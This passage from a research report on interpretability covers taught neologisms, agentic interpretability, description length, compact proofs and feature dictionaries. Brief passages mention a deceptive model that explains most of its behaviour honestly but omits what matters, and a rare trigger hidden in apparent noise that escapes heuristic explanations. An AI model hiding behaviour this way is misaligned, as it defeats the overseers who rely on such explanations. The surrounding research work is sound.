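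Hewitt and colleagues tested a better candidate for a machine concept in another experiment. They trained a word for answers that Gemini assigns a higher probability than a reference answer, which people would struggle to judge by reading. The word produced such answers 67% of the time, compared with 28% for a prompt with five examples. Brevity may explain much of this, because 63% of the word's answers were also short. When the researchers added a word asking for plenty of numbers, only 4% of answers were short and the success rate fell to 24%. That is still above the 10% for the numbers word alone, although fewer answers met the request for numbers. The concept may therefore include something besides brevity, and it would be worth testing whether people can learn it.

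### Using a word and knowing what it means

A pilot study in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) suggests that a new word can change a model's behaviour even when the model can't use the word to recognise that behaviour. The study trained words on two small models and tested whether the models could use them to recognise the behaviour in new answers. Words trained only through requests, such as "Give me a ~short answer", failed this test in 11 of 12 combinations of model, concept and training setting. Words trained through questions, such as whether an answer showed the behaviour or which of two answers showed more of it, passed for every model and concept, with one narrow failure among 18 repeated runs.

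The reverse can also happen. In their main experiments, Africa and Holmes trained words for reckless advice mostly through such questions. In the model Qwen, asking for dangerous advice in ordinary English multiplied the odds of a reckless answer over a safe one by at least 55, while the new word multiplied them by about 2 to 5 (calculated from the paper's log-probabilities). In Gemma, the new word had no such effect. Researchers should therefore test separately whether a word produces a behaviour and whether it helps a learner recognise it.

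A new word taught to a model does not always stay separate from ordinary language. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) gave a new token its meaning through documents about a special setting in which AI systems may behave unsafely. After further training on unsafe examples in that setting, prompts with similar wording brought out more unsafe behaviour even without the token, so the token had not isolated a concept that only it could express. Africa and Holmes separated their new word from ordinary language more cleanly. After they trained models further on reckless sports or financial advice labelled with the word, none of about 1,040 ordinary prompts produced an internal state close to the one the word produced. But people can already describe that concept as "reckless advice", so a word that ordinary prompts cannot imitate need not stand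 for an alien concept.

How much a name helps also depends on what its audience has already learned. In *Skill Neologisms*, Berthon, Astorga and van der Schaar (2026) gave language models three examples of XOR, the operation that outputs 1 when two bits differ. Adding the name "XOR" helped more than adding a written definition. For the opposite operation, XNOR, neither the name nor a definition helped. "XOR" is about 15 times as common as "XNOR" in recent text, so the models had probably seen it used far more often. People presumably need to see a new word in use too, since they can't interpret its embedding.

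### Teaching through dialogue

Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, propose that language models do this teaching themselves. In agentic interpretability, a model helps a person understand it over a long conversation. It tracks what the person knows and offers explanations without waiting for the right question. Their example is an imagined conversational AlphaZero that detects that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positional play. It introduces a concept called "super_chess_37", sets suitable puzzles and answers questions about it. The proposal is supported by hypothetical examples like this one rather than results with human learners.

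Its scoring rule is more concrete. After the conversation, the person sees new pairs of inputs and outputs and predicts the label for each, such as whether the model would rate the output as a good response to the input. The score is the share of predictions that match the correct labels. Where researchers cannot obtain those labels, Kim and colleagues suggest measuring success on a task instead, such as a rise in a player's chess rating.

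The main objection is that a fluent explanation may not describe what the model does. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) cites evidence that persuasive reasoning can misrepresent the criteria behind a decision, and warns that models may make things up when describing their own limitations. Gemma's Ancient Greek etymology is a harmless example. Kim and colleagues accept that models often have little insight into why they succeed or fail, and compare them to native speakers who cannot explain their own grammar.

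Testing people's predictions on new cases is a good reply to much of this objection. Suppose a model's explanation is that it prefers accurate answers, when it actually prefers long ones. A person who believes the explanation will predict the wrong choice between a short, accurate answer and a long, inaccurate one. The test must include such cases, because if every long answer is also accurate and every short one inaccurate, that person will still predict every choice correctly.

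Correct predictions do not show how the model produces its outputs. To investigate this, Kim and colleagues suggest changing parts of the model during the conversation and comparing its explanations with the effects. They also acknowledge that dialogue may be the wrong tool for a deceptive model, which could explain most of its behaviour honestly and leave out the part that matters. They consider direct inspection of the model's internals better suited to high-stakes safety work.

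Conversations are also hard to repeat, since each person's questions lead somewhere different. Kim and colleagues suggest ending each one with a written summary, which researchers could give to new learners and test in the same way. To save money during development, they would use language models in place of human learners. Machine-only synonyms are a reason not to rely on these substitutes. A model told to give a "lack" answer may respond correctly at once, while a person given the same instruction would not know what to do.

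## How long is the shortest faithful explanation?

The result of a teaching test depends on the learners and the quality of the lesson. Researchers can avoid both problems by measuring the length of the explanation itself. If even the shortest faithful explanation of a behaviour is enormous, no teacher could help a person hold all of it in mind.

### Counting the bits

The usual measure comes from the minimum description length principle, a statistical version of Occam's razor. Under this principle, the best explanation is the one with the smallest total:

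total length = bits to state the explanation + bits to correct what it fails to predict

Suppose a network gives 1,000 yes-or-no answers. Listing them takes 1,000 bits. A rule that takes 50 bits to state and gets 95% of the answers right leaves 50 exceptions, and about 286 more bits are enough to identify them, for a total of about 336 bits. If the bits for the exceptions weren't counted, a vague rule could be rated the best explanation just because it is short.

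The length of an explanation is meaningful only at a stated accuracy. With the same approach, explaining this network takes 50 bits at 95% accuracy and 336 bits at 100%. A comparison of two explanations therefore needs to hold accuracy constant or report both length and accuracy.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which looks for mathematical explanations of neural networks, applies a similar idea to mechanisms. Jacob Hilton described its method, surprise accounting, in *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (ARC, June 2024). The method adds the surprise of the explanation itself, which is roughly the number of free choices or coincidences in it, to how surprising the behaviour still is to someone who has the explanation.

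Hilton's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs, each true or false. The circuit looks random but outputs TRUE for all 256 possible inputs. Someone with no explanation would expect TRUE half the time, so recording each output takes one bit. An OR gate with random inputs outputs TRUE three times in four, so noticing that the last gate is an OR gate reduces this to log₂(1/0.75), or about 0.42 bits, per output.

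| What someone has noticed | Bits for the explanation | Bits left for the outputs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR gate | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also how the NOT gates in the two halves correspond | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also that each AND in one half corresponds to an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The full pattern means that one half of the circuit always computes the opposite of the other. One of them must be TRUE, so the final OR gate always outputs TRUE. "It always outputs TRUE" is a shorter description, but it covers only the outputs, not the reason for them.

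Noticing the pattern of NOT gates added 15 bits to the explanation and cut the total by less than a tenth of a bit. A researcher might reasonably have given up at that point, although the total could still fall by another seven bits. The best known explanation can therefore be long even when one more observation would lead to a short one.

ARC suggests comparing the total surprise with the amount of optimisation that produced the behaviour. If they match, we have no reason to expect a better explanation. Hilton could be confident about his circuit because he had built one half at random and made the other its opposite. Nobody has that kind of knowledge about a trained network. If a network has memorised facts and no explanation has a lower total surprise than a lookup table, ARC considers the table good enough. A long table would make this a case of complexity.

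### Shorter proofs of a network's accuracy

Unlike the parts of Hilton's circuit, the parts of a trained network do only approximately what an explanation claims. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) dealt with this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* by turning explanations into proofs. They trained 151 small transformers, the kind of network behind language models, to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. On average, the networks answered 99.92% of the about 16.8 million possible inputs correctly.

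Each proof includes a calculation that yields a minimum accuracy for the network. Gross and colleagues measure the proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in that calculation. Understanding the network should allow a shorter calculation than trying every input, which is the only option for someone who knows nothing about it.

They found that the networks work in a simple way. An attention head, a component that sets how much weight each input number gets, multiplies a number's weight by about 3.4 for each increase of 1 in its value. The head then copies what it attends to into the output. The order of the numbers hardly matters. For the input (3, 17, 42, 9), nearly all the weight goes to 42.

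| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | about 2⁴⁷ | 0.9992 | about 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | about 2²⁵ | 0.9531 | about 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | about 2²¹ | 0.702 | about 2¹³ |

The brute-force proof runs the network on every input. The cubic proof, whose computation grows with the cube of the number of possible values, checks only simple inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. Gross and colleagues proved that if a network of this design answers the simple inputs correctly, it also answers the rest correctly. For example, checking the inputs made from 42, 9 and 3 and those made from 42, 9 and 17 covers (3, 17, 42, 9). The cubic proof is about four million times shorter than the brute-force proof, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower.

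The sub-cubic proof avoids checking every combination of three numbers by grouping the smaller numbers together and assuming the worst about their effect. It does the same for separate parts of the network. This makes the proof another 16 times shorter but lowers the minimum accuracy it can guarantee by 25 points, although the networks' actual accuracy is unchanged.

Better understanding recovers some of this loss. Suppose that one part of a network adds y to a score and another subtracts y, where y can be anything from 0 to 10. The sum is always 0. A proof that takes the worst case for each part separately uses y = 0 for the first and y = 10 for the second, so it must allow for a sum of −10. Someone who knows that both parts depend on the same y can use one value for both and prove that the sum is 0. Gross and colleagues used a similar trick in the sub-cubic proof, which raised the guarantee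 from 0.349 to 0.702 with about the same number of operations. Among proofs that simplified the attention head in the same way, guarantees also tended to be higher for networks that fitted the simplification better. A tight guarantee is therefore evidence that an explanation is faithful, if the proof is much shorter than brute force.

Unexplained dimensions are the numbers that someone must still measure after accepting the structure a proof assumes. Brute force assumes no structure, so it needs 64 output scores for each of 64⁴ inputs, a total of 64⁵, or 2³⁰, numbers. The cubic proof splits the network into five tables with a total of 12,800 entries, or about 2¹⁴.

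The whole network has only 8,320 weights (arithmetic), or about 2¹³, so even the sub-cubic proof leaves roughly as many numbers free as the network contains. "Attend to the largest number and copy it" is one short sentence, but turning it into a guarantee takes thousands of measured numbers. Unexplained dimensions therefore measure how much of a proof is still brute-force checking, and are a poor guide to how much a person would have to learn.

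### Is the leftover noise complex or unexplained?

Small errors account for much of the lost accuracy. In the table that controls attention, one pattern is about 620 times as strong as the next, so replacing the table with that pattern alone causes little error. But the table is a product of several matrices. Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst possible way. Their bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, so the resulting proof guaranteed almost nothing.

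A hundred independent errors of +1 or −1 typically add up to about 10 in either direction, but a worst-case bound must allow for 100. Depth makes this worse, because if each of ten layers can at most double an error, the bound must allow for 1,024 times the original error. Gross and colleagues call such errors structureless, and speculate that there is often no short, readable reason why they don't compound.

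Whether this counts as complexity depends on what needs explaining. If the errors have no structure, explaining them exactly is a case of complexity, as with random labels. But most people would rather know why the network picks the largest number. A short answer in familiar terms is that the remaining errors are small and unrelated, so they mostly cancel, though nobody can prove this without a lot of computation.

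ARC considers proof too strict a standard for large networks, because a lack of structure is hard to prove. Mathematicians have not even proved that each digit appears equally often in π. ARC's alternative, a heuristic explanation, assumes that there is no structure until somebody points some out. For the networks that find the largest number, heuristic explanations gave estimates much closer to the true accuracy than the proven bounds were. But a heuristic explanation can be wrong. If someone had hidden a rare trigger in what looks like noise, the estimate would not account for it until somebody found it.

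Something that looks like a black box can also turn out to have a short explanation. Yip and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, studied networks that add numbers the way hours add on a clock face. One layer seemed to need checking input by input. They found that its units approximate an integral by adding up the areas of rectangles, and they used this to bound the layer's errors with far less computation. Integration is a familiar concept, so the layer's behaviour just hadn't been explained yet. A weak bound is therefore a reason to keep looking for structure, and it shows complexity only if a thorough search finds none.

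### Larger networks

Longer inputs are not the main obstacle. Gross and colleagues applied their proofs to networks that find the largest of 5, 10 or 20 numbers. Brute force on 20 numbers would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, roughly 2⁷⁰ times as many as training the language model GPT-3. The cubic proof took under two minutes to guarantee 88.4% accuracy.

Language models are much harder. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes a way to generate proofs automatically from a crosscoder, a dictionary of features that spans several layers. Its main test used a model with 33 million weights that writes simple stories. The bounds were informative within a single layer but uninformative for the whole model.

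Explanations are long partly because features interact. In one layer, keeping only the strongest feature at each unit preserved 10% of the performance that the full dictionary recovered. Training the crosscoder with a penalty on interactions raised this to 63%. The language model was the same in both cases, so some of the apparent complexity came from the choice of dictionary.

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, measured the errors of sparse autoencoders and a related tool when the wording of a sentence changes slightly. They searched for the largest error they could cause and also proved an upper limit, so the true worst case lies between the two. In GPT-2, an older language model, both the largest error found and the proven limit rose in later layers, so the higher limits there can't be due only to loose proofs.

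The same two-sided approach could help with structureless noise. If researchers can cause errors nearly as large as the proven limit, the explanation is inaccurate. If they can't, the limit may be higher than necessary, or their search may have missed larger errors. Ladner and Althoff also retrained one autoencoder and cut the proven limit by about 90%, again without changing the model. Their verification methods do not yet scale to a complete language model, so they checked each layer separately.

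### The length of a feature dictionary

Description length can also help researchers choose a dictionary of features in the first place. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, imagine sending a network's activations to a friend, with a fixed tolerance for error. The sender transmits the dictionary once. For each token (a word or part of a word), the sender then transmits which features are active and how strongly:

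bits per token ≈ active features × (bits for each strength + log₂ of dictionary size)

An MDL-SAE is the sparse autoencoder with the shortest description whose error stays within the tolerance. In one GPT-2 autoencoder, about 65 of 25,000 features are active on each token. Identifying each active feature takes about 14.6 bits and recording its strength takes 7, for a total of about 1,405 bits per token. Sending all 768 activations directly, at 7 bits each, would take 5,376.

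The opposite extreme is a dictionary with a separate entry for every possible text of 128 tokens. Only one feature is active at a time, but identifying it takes about 2,000 bits. Ayonrinde and colleagues report a total of 13,993 bits, apparently because they multiplied two terms that their formula adds. Adding them gives about 2,006. The ordinary autoencoder still has the shortest description, but by a much smaller margin. It captures only 93% of the variation in the activations, while both alternatives are exact, so the comparison does not hold accuracy constant.

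An experiment with images of handwritten digits compared autoencoders that had the same error. Those with small dictionaries learned dots and fragments, and those with very large ones learned something close to whole digits. The shortest description used pen strokes, which can be combined to make many digits. This is encouraging because a person might also describe handwriting in strokes.

Description length also shows when an extra concept is worth having. Suppose features A and B are each active 10% of the time. If they are independent, describing them separately takes about 0.94 bits per token, and adding a third feature for "both A and B" raises this slightly, to 0.95. If each is active 90% of the time when the other is, the third feature lowers the total to 0.60. Counting active features instead of bits would favour the third feature in both cases, which is one reason large dictionaries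 fill up with near-duplicates.

These figures exclude the dictionary, which for GPT-2 is 25,000 directions of 768 numbers each. Spread over billions of tokens, the dictionary adds a negligible length per token, but a person has to learn what its entries mean before they can understand any message. The most efficient dictionary for a computer may be far too big for a human reader. A later method, parameter decomposition, also applies description length to a network's weights.

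### Three accounts of the same networks

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a way to score any explanation of a mechanism, whatever method produced it. Compact proofs have helped to judge a dispute about networks that combine reorderings (permutations) of five items. Such a network receives two of the 120 possible permutations and must output the single permutation that has the same effect as applying one after the other.

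In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) concluded that the networks turn each permutation into a matrix and multiply the matrices. This account predicts two patterns, which together explained 84.8% of the variation in one network's output scores. Removing everything else did not increase that network's errors.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, studied the same kind of network and found no evidence of matrix multiplication, apart from a trivial case. They argued that each unit sorts permutations into sets called cosets, such as all those that put a certain item in a certain position, and that together the units rule out every answer but one. When they changed the networks in ways that should help or harm this mechanism, performance changed as they expected. They also argued that most of the evidence for matrix multiplication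 fitted their account equally well.

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) identified structure that both teams had missed. The networks use small sets of points, and every permutation rearranges the points within each set, much as turning a tetrahedron moves its corners onto one another. In an idealised network of this kind, checking one input is enough to check all 14,400. The rest of the proof bounds how far the real network departs from the ideal.

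Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks and tried to prove their accuracy. Using the coset account, they could guarantee only 0% accuracy for every network. Using their own account, they could guarantee 50.4% on average, and this took 0.75 seconds, compared with 2.20 seconds for brute force. The guarantee was close to 100% for about half the networks and 0% for the rest. On inspection, 45 networks departed from their account in identifiable ways. The average guarantee for the other 55 was 91.7%.

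The proofs distinguished between the explanations better than the earlier experiments did. When Wu and colleagues repeated Stander's interventions on a network that the coset account could not fit, the effects were in the same direction as before. But a guarantee of 0% does not refute the coset account, because Wu's team had to translate their rivals' informal explanation into a proof, and they accept that some of their worst-case assumptions may have been too harsh. The comparison would be fairer if each team wrote its own proof.

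Both earlier teams had noticed something true. Wu and colleagues show that a unit's response to one input has the structure they describe exactly when it has both properties the earlier teams reported. They coined a name for their sets of points but built the idea from standard mathematics. For about half of the networks, then, this was a missing-explanation case. Somebody may still find a short explanation for the others.

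### What a short or a long result shows

If a short explanation meets the required accuracy, the behaviour is not too complex to explain at that accuracy, and no later discovery can reverse this. If the explanation uses only familiar concepts, the behaviour simply had not been explained yet. If it needs a new concept, the behaviour is more likely to depend on an unfamiliar concept. People may still be unable to use a short explanation, just as they can state the recipe for perfect chess but can't carry it out.

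A long explanation is only weak evidence that a behaviour is complex, because it sets an upper limit on the length of the shortest one. The behaviour may be complex, but it may also have a pattern nobody has noticed, the vocabulary may lack a useful concept, or the standard of proof may be too strict. Trying other vocabularies can help separate these possibilities, and in some artificial cases researchers can prove that no shorter explanation exists.

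It also helps to report the explanation's length at several levels of accuracy. If 50 bits explain 95% of a behaviour and the rest takes hundreds more, the main rule is simple and any complexity lies in the exceptions, so researchers can judge the two separately. If every small gain in accuracy takes about the same number of bits, and no short rule covers most cases, the behaviour is more likely to be a large collection of small rules.

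## Is an explanation long because the behaviour is complex or because a concept is missing?

Adding a concept to the vocabulary and measuring the explanation's length again is one way to tell whether the behaviour or the vocabulary made it long. A concept that people lack should shorten many explanations, by more in total than the length of its definition.

### Comparing two vocabularies

The comparison below is this report's own construction, not an established test. It applies the minimum description length principle to a group of behaviours instead of a single one. Researchers choose behaviours that might share a concept and fix the accuracy that every explanation must reach. They write the shortest explanation of each behaviour they can find in existing concepts. Then they define one new concept in existing terms and write the explanations again with its help. The new concept pays for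 itself if

(L₁ + … + Lₙ) − (L′₁ + … + L′ₙ) > D

Here L₁ to Lₙ are the lengths of the explanations in existing concepts, L′₁ to L′ₙ are their lengths with the new concept, and D is the length of that concept's definition.

Suppose each behaviour takes 500 bits to explain using existing concepts. Concepts A and B each take 400 bits to define, but A cuts each explanation to 120 bits, while B cuts it only to 480 bits.

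| Total bits, including the definition | Existing concepts | With concept A | With concept B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 behaviour | 500 | 520 | 880 |
| 10 behaviours | 5,000 | 1,600 | 5,200 |
| 100 behaviours | 50,000 | 12,400 | 48,400 |

For ten behaviours, using concept A cuts the total length of the explanations by about two-thirds, which suggests that they were long because an unfamiliar concept was missing. Using concept B increases the total length, which suggests that the behaviour is complex, although some other concept might still shorten the explanations.

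For one behaviour, even concept A makes the total longer, so a single behaviour cannot settle the matter, whatever the numbers. The Kolmogorov complexity of a function is the length of the shortest program that computes it. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) describes a theorem that changing the programming language alters this length by at most a constant, roughly the length of a program that translates between the languages. Similarly, anyone who can explain a behaviour in 120 bits with concept A can explain it in about 520 bits without A, by writing out the definition first. If researchers had known only a 900-bit explanation in existing concepts, concept A would have led them to a shorter one, also in those concepts, that they had missed.

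To decide between the cases, researchers need to know how long each explanation remains, as well as whether the concept reduces the total length. Concept B offsets the length of its own definition at 20 behaviours and reduces the total by about 3% at 100, but each behaviour still takes 480 bits, so the concept is a handy abbreviation that leaves nearly all the complexity in place. A group can also be mixed. If concept A shortened four of the ten explanations and left six at 500 bits, the total would be 3,880 bits, and researchers should judge the two sets separately.

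Researchers should choose the behaviours before they know which ones the concept helps explain, and keep some back as a test. A real concept should also cut the explanation of each held-back behaviour to about 120 bits, since the definition has already been counted. Researchers also need to include the full definition in the count, because people can't learn a concept from an invented word alone. If concept A means something that people can already say in two words, its definition might take only 20 bits, and explaining even one behaviour would take only 140. In that case, people already had the concept and lacked only the explanation.

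### Complexity gathered into one part

The definition of concept A is almost as long as one of the original explanations, so the complexity remains, but a person has to learn it only once. An alien concept is therefore complexity that one reusable definition can capture. In a complexity case, the details differ too much between behaviours for one definition to cover them.

The difference between a complex behaviour and a missing concept is therefore a matter of degree. A definition of four million bits would be worth storing on a computer if it shortened a billion explanations, but nobody could read it. People might still learn the concept from examples, as they learn to recognise faces without being able to write down how. The length of a definition is an imperfect guide to how hard a concept is to learn, so a teaching test is a useful check.

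A behaviour can be complex even if it splits into simple parts. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) cites a result that every function a computer can calculate efficiently splits into simpler functions, each of which depends on only a few variables. The number of these functions grows no faster than a polynomial, but there can still be millions of them. The comparison depends on how often the same parts recur.

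### Why researchers get only upper limits

No general procedure can find the shortest explanation. Suppose a program of 10,000 bits could compute the Kolmogorov complexity of any text. A slightly longer program could use it to check all possible texts in order and print the first one whose complexity exceeds a million bits. But this second program would describe that text in far fewer than a million bits, which is a contradiction.

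Trying every shorter program does not work either, because some never stop running and no general method can identify them all. A time limit would remove that problem, but there are about 10¹⁵⁰ programs of 500 bits to try.

Each figure is therefore only an upper limit on the length of the shortest explanation. We can't conclude from the 1,600 bits that people needed concept A, because somebody may still find short explanations in familiar terms. We can conclude even less from the 5,200 bits, because another concept might succeed where B failed. Researchers could also make a new vocabulary seem to shorten explanations more than it does by searching harder in it than in the old one, so both searches should use the same method and effort.

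Researchers who know how a behaviour arose can sometimes set a lower limit on the length of its description. Rao notes that there are fewer than 2ᵏ⁺¹ programs of k bits or less, so fewer than 2ᵏ⁺¹ functions can have descriptions that short. Of all possible tables of 1,000 yes-or-no answers, fewer than one in a thousand has a description shorter than 990 bits. Researchers who train a network on 1,000 random labels can therefore be almost certain that no description of the labels is much shorter than 1,000 bits. They can't be as certain about behaviour learned from ordinary text or images, which are full of patterns.

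### Hard searches for small explanations

More limited kinds of explanation are also hard to shorten. A sufficient reason is a set of input features, such as pixels, that keeps a network's answer the same when the other features change. In *Explain Yourself, Briefly!* (2025), Bassan, Eliav and Gur proved that finding the smallest such set is NP-complete even if the other features take fixed default values. For an NP-complete problem, people can check a proposed solution quickly, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. Finding the smallest set is harder still if the answer must stay the same for all nearby values of the other features.

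Settling for a set close to the smallest doesn't make the problem much easier. For an input with n features, Bassan and colleagues proved that it is NP-hard to guarantee a set within a factor of n¹⁻ᵋ of the smallest, for any ε above zero. The set of all n features is always within a factor of n, so it is NP-hard to guarantee anything much better than listing every feature.

Finding a short explanation of a network's inner workings is similarly hard. A sufficient circuit is a set of neurons that reproduces a behaviour without the rest of the network. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) showed that finding a sufficient circuit below a given size is NP-complete for a single input. Requiring the circuit to work for all inputs puts the problem in a class that researchers believe is harder. Using shallower networks does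 not remove the difficulty.

An easier task is to find a circuit in which at least one neuron is known to be essential. Researchers can remove neurons one by one until the output changes, then put the last one back. The remaining circuit works, and removing that neuron breaks it, but many of its other neurons may be unnecessary. Adolfi and colleagues argue that a popular automated method, which discards components whose removal has little effect, is suited to this easier task and unlikely to solve the harder one. The circuits it finds may therefore make a behaviour look more complex than it is.

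Checking a proposed concept can be much easier than finding one. Adolfi and colleagues show that there is an efficient way to find neurons that respond strongly to every input in one set and weakly to every input in another. If somebody suspects that a network represents a certain idea in single neurons, they can collect examples with and without that idea and search for neurons that distinguish them. This can narrow the list of concepts to consider, but the length of an explanation that uses each concept must still be measured separately.

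These hardness results concern the worst case. Bassan and colleagues caution that these results do not directly determine how long approximate methods take in practice. Adolfi and colleagues allow that trained networks may have helpful structure, although they think the evidence so far suggests otherwise.

For sufficient reasons, researchers can sometimes find a lower limit as well. In *Towards Formal XAI*, Bassan and Katz (2022) look for single features that can change the network's answer on their own. Every sufficient reason must include all of these. They then look for pairs of other features that can change the answer together, and every sufficient reason must include at least one feature from each pair. No explanation can have fewer features than it takes to meet both requirements. If that minimum is five and the researchers have found an explanation with seven features, theirs is at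 most 1.4 times as large as the smallest.

Newer methods work on larger networks, but the explanations they produce may still contain removable features. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) discards many features at once, then measures how far the result could be from an explanation with no removable features. The paper applies this to an image classifier for which exact methods are impractical. Even an explanation with no removable features may not be the smallest. In one of the paper's examples, two features together guarantee an answer and neither can be removed, but a third feature could guarantee it alone.

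All these methods identify which inputs matter but don't explain what the network does with them. If researchers could find similar lower limits for explanations of mechanisms, a long explanation would be much stronger evidence of complexity.

### Two faithful explanations of one network

The same network can have more than one faithful explanation. The two-input network at the start of this report outputs h₁ − 2h₂, where h₁ counts the inputs that are on and h₂ is 1 only when both are on.

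The difference h₁ − h₂ is 1 whenever at least one input is on, which is the logical operation OR, and h₂ is the operation AND. The output is therefore also OR minus AND. The counting and logical accounts both match every activation exactly, because they combine the same two numbers in different ways. We can't tell from the weights whether the network counts or uses logic.

Experiments that change a network's activations can rule out many explanations, but several may remain. The same algorithm may match different sets of directions in one network equally well. Sutter and colleagues, cited by Gauderis and colleagues, show that researchers can even match any algorithm to any network if they place no limits on how the network may represent a concept. Limiting the search to simple representations, such as single directions, avoids this. Researchers can also count the translation between network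 and concept as part of the explanation's length, so that a contrived match makes the explanation much longer.

If a behaviour has two short explanations, one that uses an unfamiliar concept and one that uses only familiar concepts, people do not need the unfamiliar concept to understand the behaviour. Finding a concept that shortens explanations does not prove that the network depends on that concept and no other.

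### The reader's share of the cost

Gauderis and colleagues divide the length of an explanation into two parts. Representation complexity is the length needed to describe the network's components and how they connect, which researchers can measure without considering who the reader is. Interpretation complexity is the length needed to relate those components to ideas the reader already has. They call this second part subjective because it depends on the reader's goals, prior knowledge and computing power.

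Rewriting a network in simpler components therefore improves an explanation only if it shortens the explanation by at least as much as it lengthens the definitions. In the worked example, concept A brings the ten explanations down to 1,200 bits, plus 400 for its definition. A specialist who knows a related idea might need only 50 bits to learn the concept, for a total of 1,250. A beginner might need 4,000, for a total of 5,200, and would be better off with the original explanations. Only the reader differs between these two cases, so anyone giving a verdict should say whose vocabulary they are assuming.

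Gauderis and colleagues also require an explanation of each component to be detailed enough to reconstruct what that component does, within a chosen tolerance. Otherwise "a mathematical function" would be a true and very short description of every part of every network. The same rule would keep vague concepts from being favoured when vocabularies are compared.

### When no short explanation exists

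Wolfram argues in *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* that training usually finds complicated computations that happen to give the right results, rather than building orderly mechanisms. He relates this to computational irreducibility. A process is computationally irreducible if nobody can work out its outcome faster than by running it step by step. He expects researchers to find some regularities, but no "general narrative explanation" of what a trained system does.

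His evidence comes from very simple systems. In one, each cell in a grid follows one of two rules, and the goal is a pattern of cells that lasts exactly 50 steps. He changed one rule choice at a time at random, keeping the changes that didn't make the result worse, until he reached that goal. Different runs reached different solutions, and most looked as if they happened to work. A person can build a simple solution by placing one instance of the second rule in the right spot, but random changes normally miss it.

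This is a good reason not to assume that a trained network solves a task in the simplest way. It is weaker evidence that no short explanation exists, because Wolfram judges mainly by how complicated the patterns look. Hilton's circuit of logic gates also looked random until someone noticed that one half was the opposite of the other.

A behaviour can also be irreducible even when its explanation is short. In another of Wolfram's systems, the pattern dies out after 40 steps. Its rule is a list of 27 entries, each one of three colours, which takes about 43 bits to state (27 × log₂ 3). The rule is short and completely faithful, but there may be no quicker way to see why the pattern stops at step 40 than to run it. This is more like the recipe for perfect chess than a tax code, because the hard part is carrying out the explanation. Gauderis and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary measures of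 complexity assume unlimited computing power and so describe human readers poorly.

Rao proves that any account significantly simpler than a model must disagree with it on at least one input. Simplicity is measured by the length of the shortest program that gives the same outputs, not by the number of weights, so a network with a billion weights that always answers "yes" has a very short, exact description of its outputs. The theorem also holds if the simpler account is wrong on only one input, so it does not show that any particular network is hard to explain.

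Rao's proof supports the claim that almost any explanation of a random yes-or-no function must be wrong at least a quarter of the time if it is up to about 18% as long as the full list of answers (arithmetic). Rao makes the stronger claim that this holds for explanations of any length short of the full list. That goes too far, because someone could list 60% of the answers, guess "no" for the rest, and be right about 80% of the time. Random functions are still very hard to compress, but they can be described more briefly if some errors are acceptable.

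Accepting errors can shorten an explanation far more when the behaviour is more regular. Rao considers smooth functions, whose outputs change only gradually with their inputs, and describes them by dividing the inputs into a grid and giving one value per cell. With ten inputs, doubling the permitted error halves the number of divisions along each input, which cuts the number of cells by a factor of 1,024. So an approximate explanation may be short enough to use when an exact one would be far too long.

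Whether an explanation is good enough depends on which errors matter. An explanation that is wrong on one input in a million has a tiny average error, but if that input triggers a dangerous action, the worst-case error matters more than the average. Explanations can also be much shorter if they cover only a limited set of inputs, just as one employee's tax return involves only a few pages of the tax code. Such an explanation may be enough to understand one decision. But if each of 10,000 such sets needs its own explanation, the behaviour is still too complex for anyone who must understand all of it.

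## Does an unexplained signal work in other models?

Researchers can't measure the length of an explanation until they have one, but they can check whether an unexplained signal also works in other models. If it helps models trained separately from different random starting weights, it probably reflects something in the data. If it works only in one model and in copies of that model that were trained further, it is more likely to be an accident of that model's weights.

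Whether an unexplained signal works in other models is a narrower question than whether separately trained models organise all their knowledge alike. Most of the evidence comes from image changes that people can't see and from traits that pass between models through data that seem unrelated to those traits.

### Training on pictures that look mislabelled

The altered picture of a panda that a classifier labelled a gibbon is called an adversarial example. Many such pictures, made to fool one network, also fooled others and even produced the same wrong label. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner, 2020) recounts that researchers first expected each picture to fool only the network it was made for.

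In an influential paper, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed that the faint patterns really help predict what a picture shows. They defined a feature as a function f that assigns a number to each picture x. For two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y · f(x) is positive. It is robust if the average stays positive after an attacker makes the most damaging change to each picture that a fixed limit allows.

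A non-robust feature is useful but not robust. Suppose the average is 0.1 and an invisible change can lower it by 0.3. The feature helps on ordinary pictures, but an attacker can push the average down to −0.2, which makes the feature point to the wrong class.

To test the idea, Ilyas and colleagues took a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. For each training picture, they chose a new class and altered the pixels slightly until the classifier predicted that class. They then changed the label to match. A picture that still looked like a dog might now be labelled "cat", so the labels looked wrong to a person. They trained a new network on these pictures alone and tested it on ordinary pictures with correct labels.

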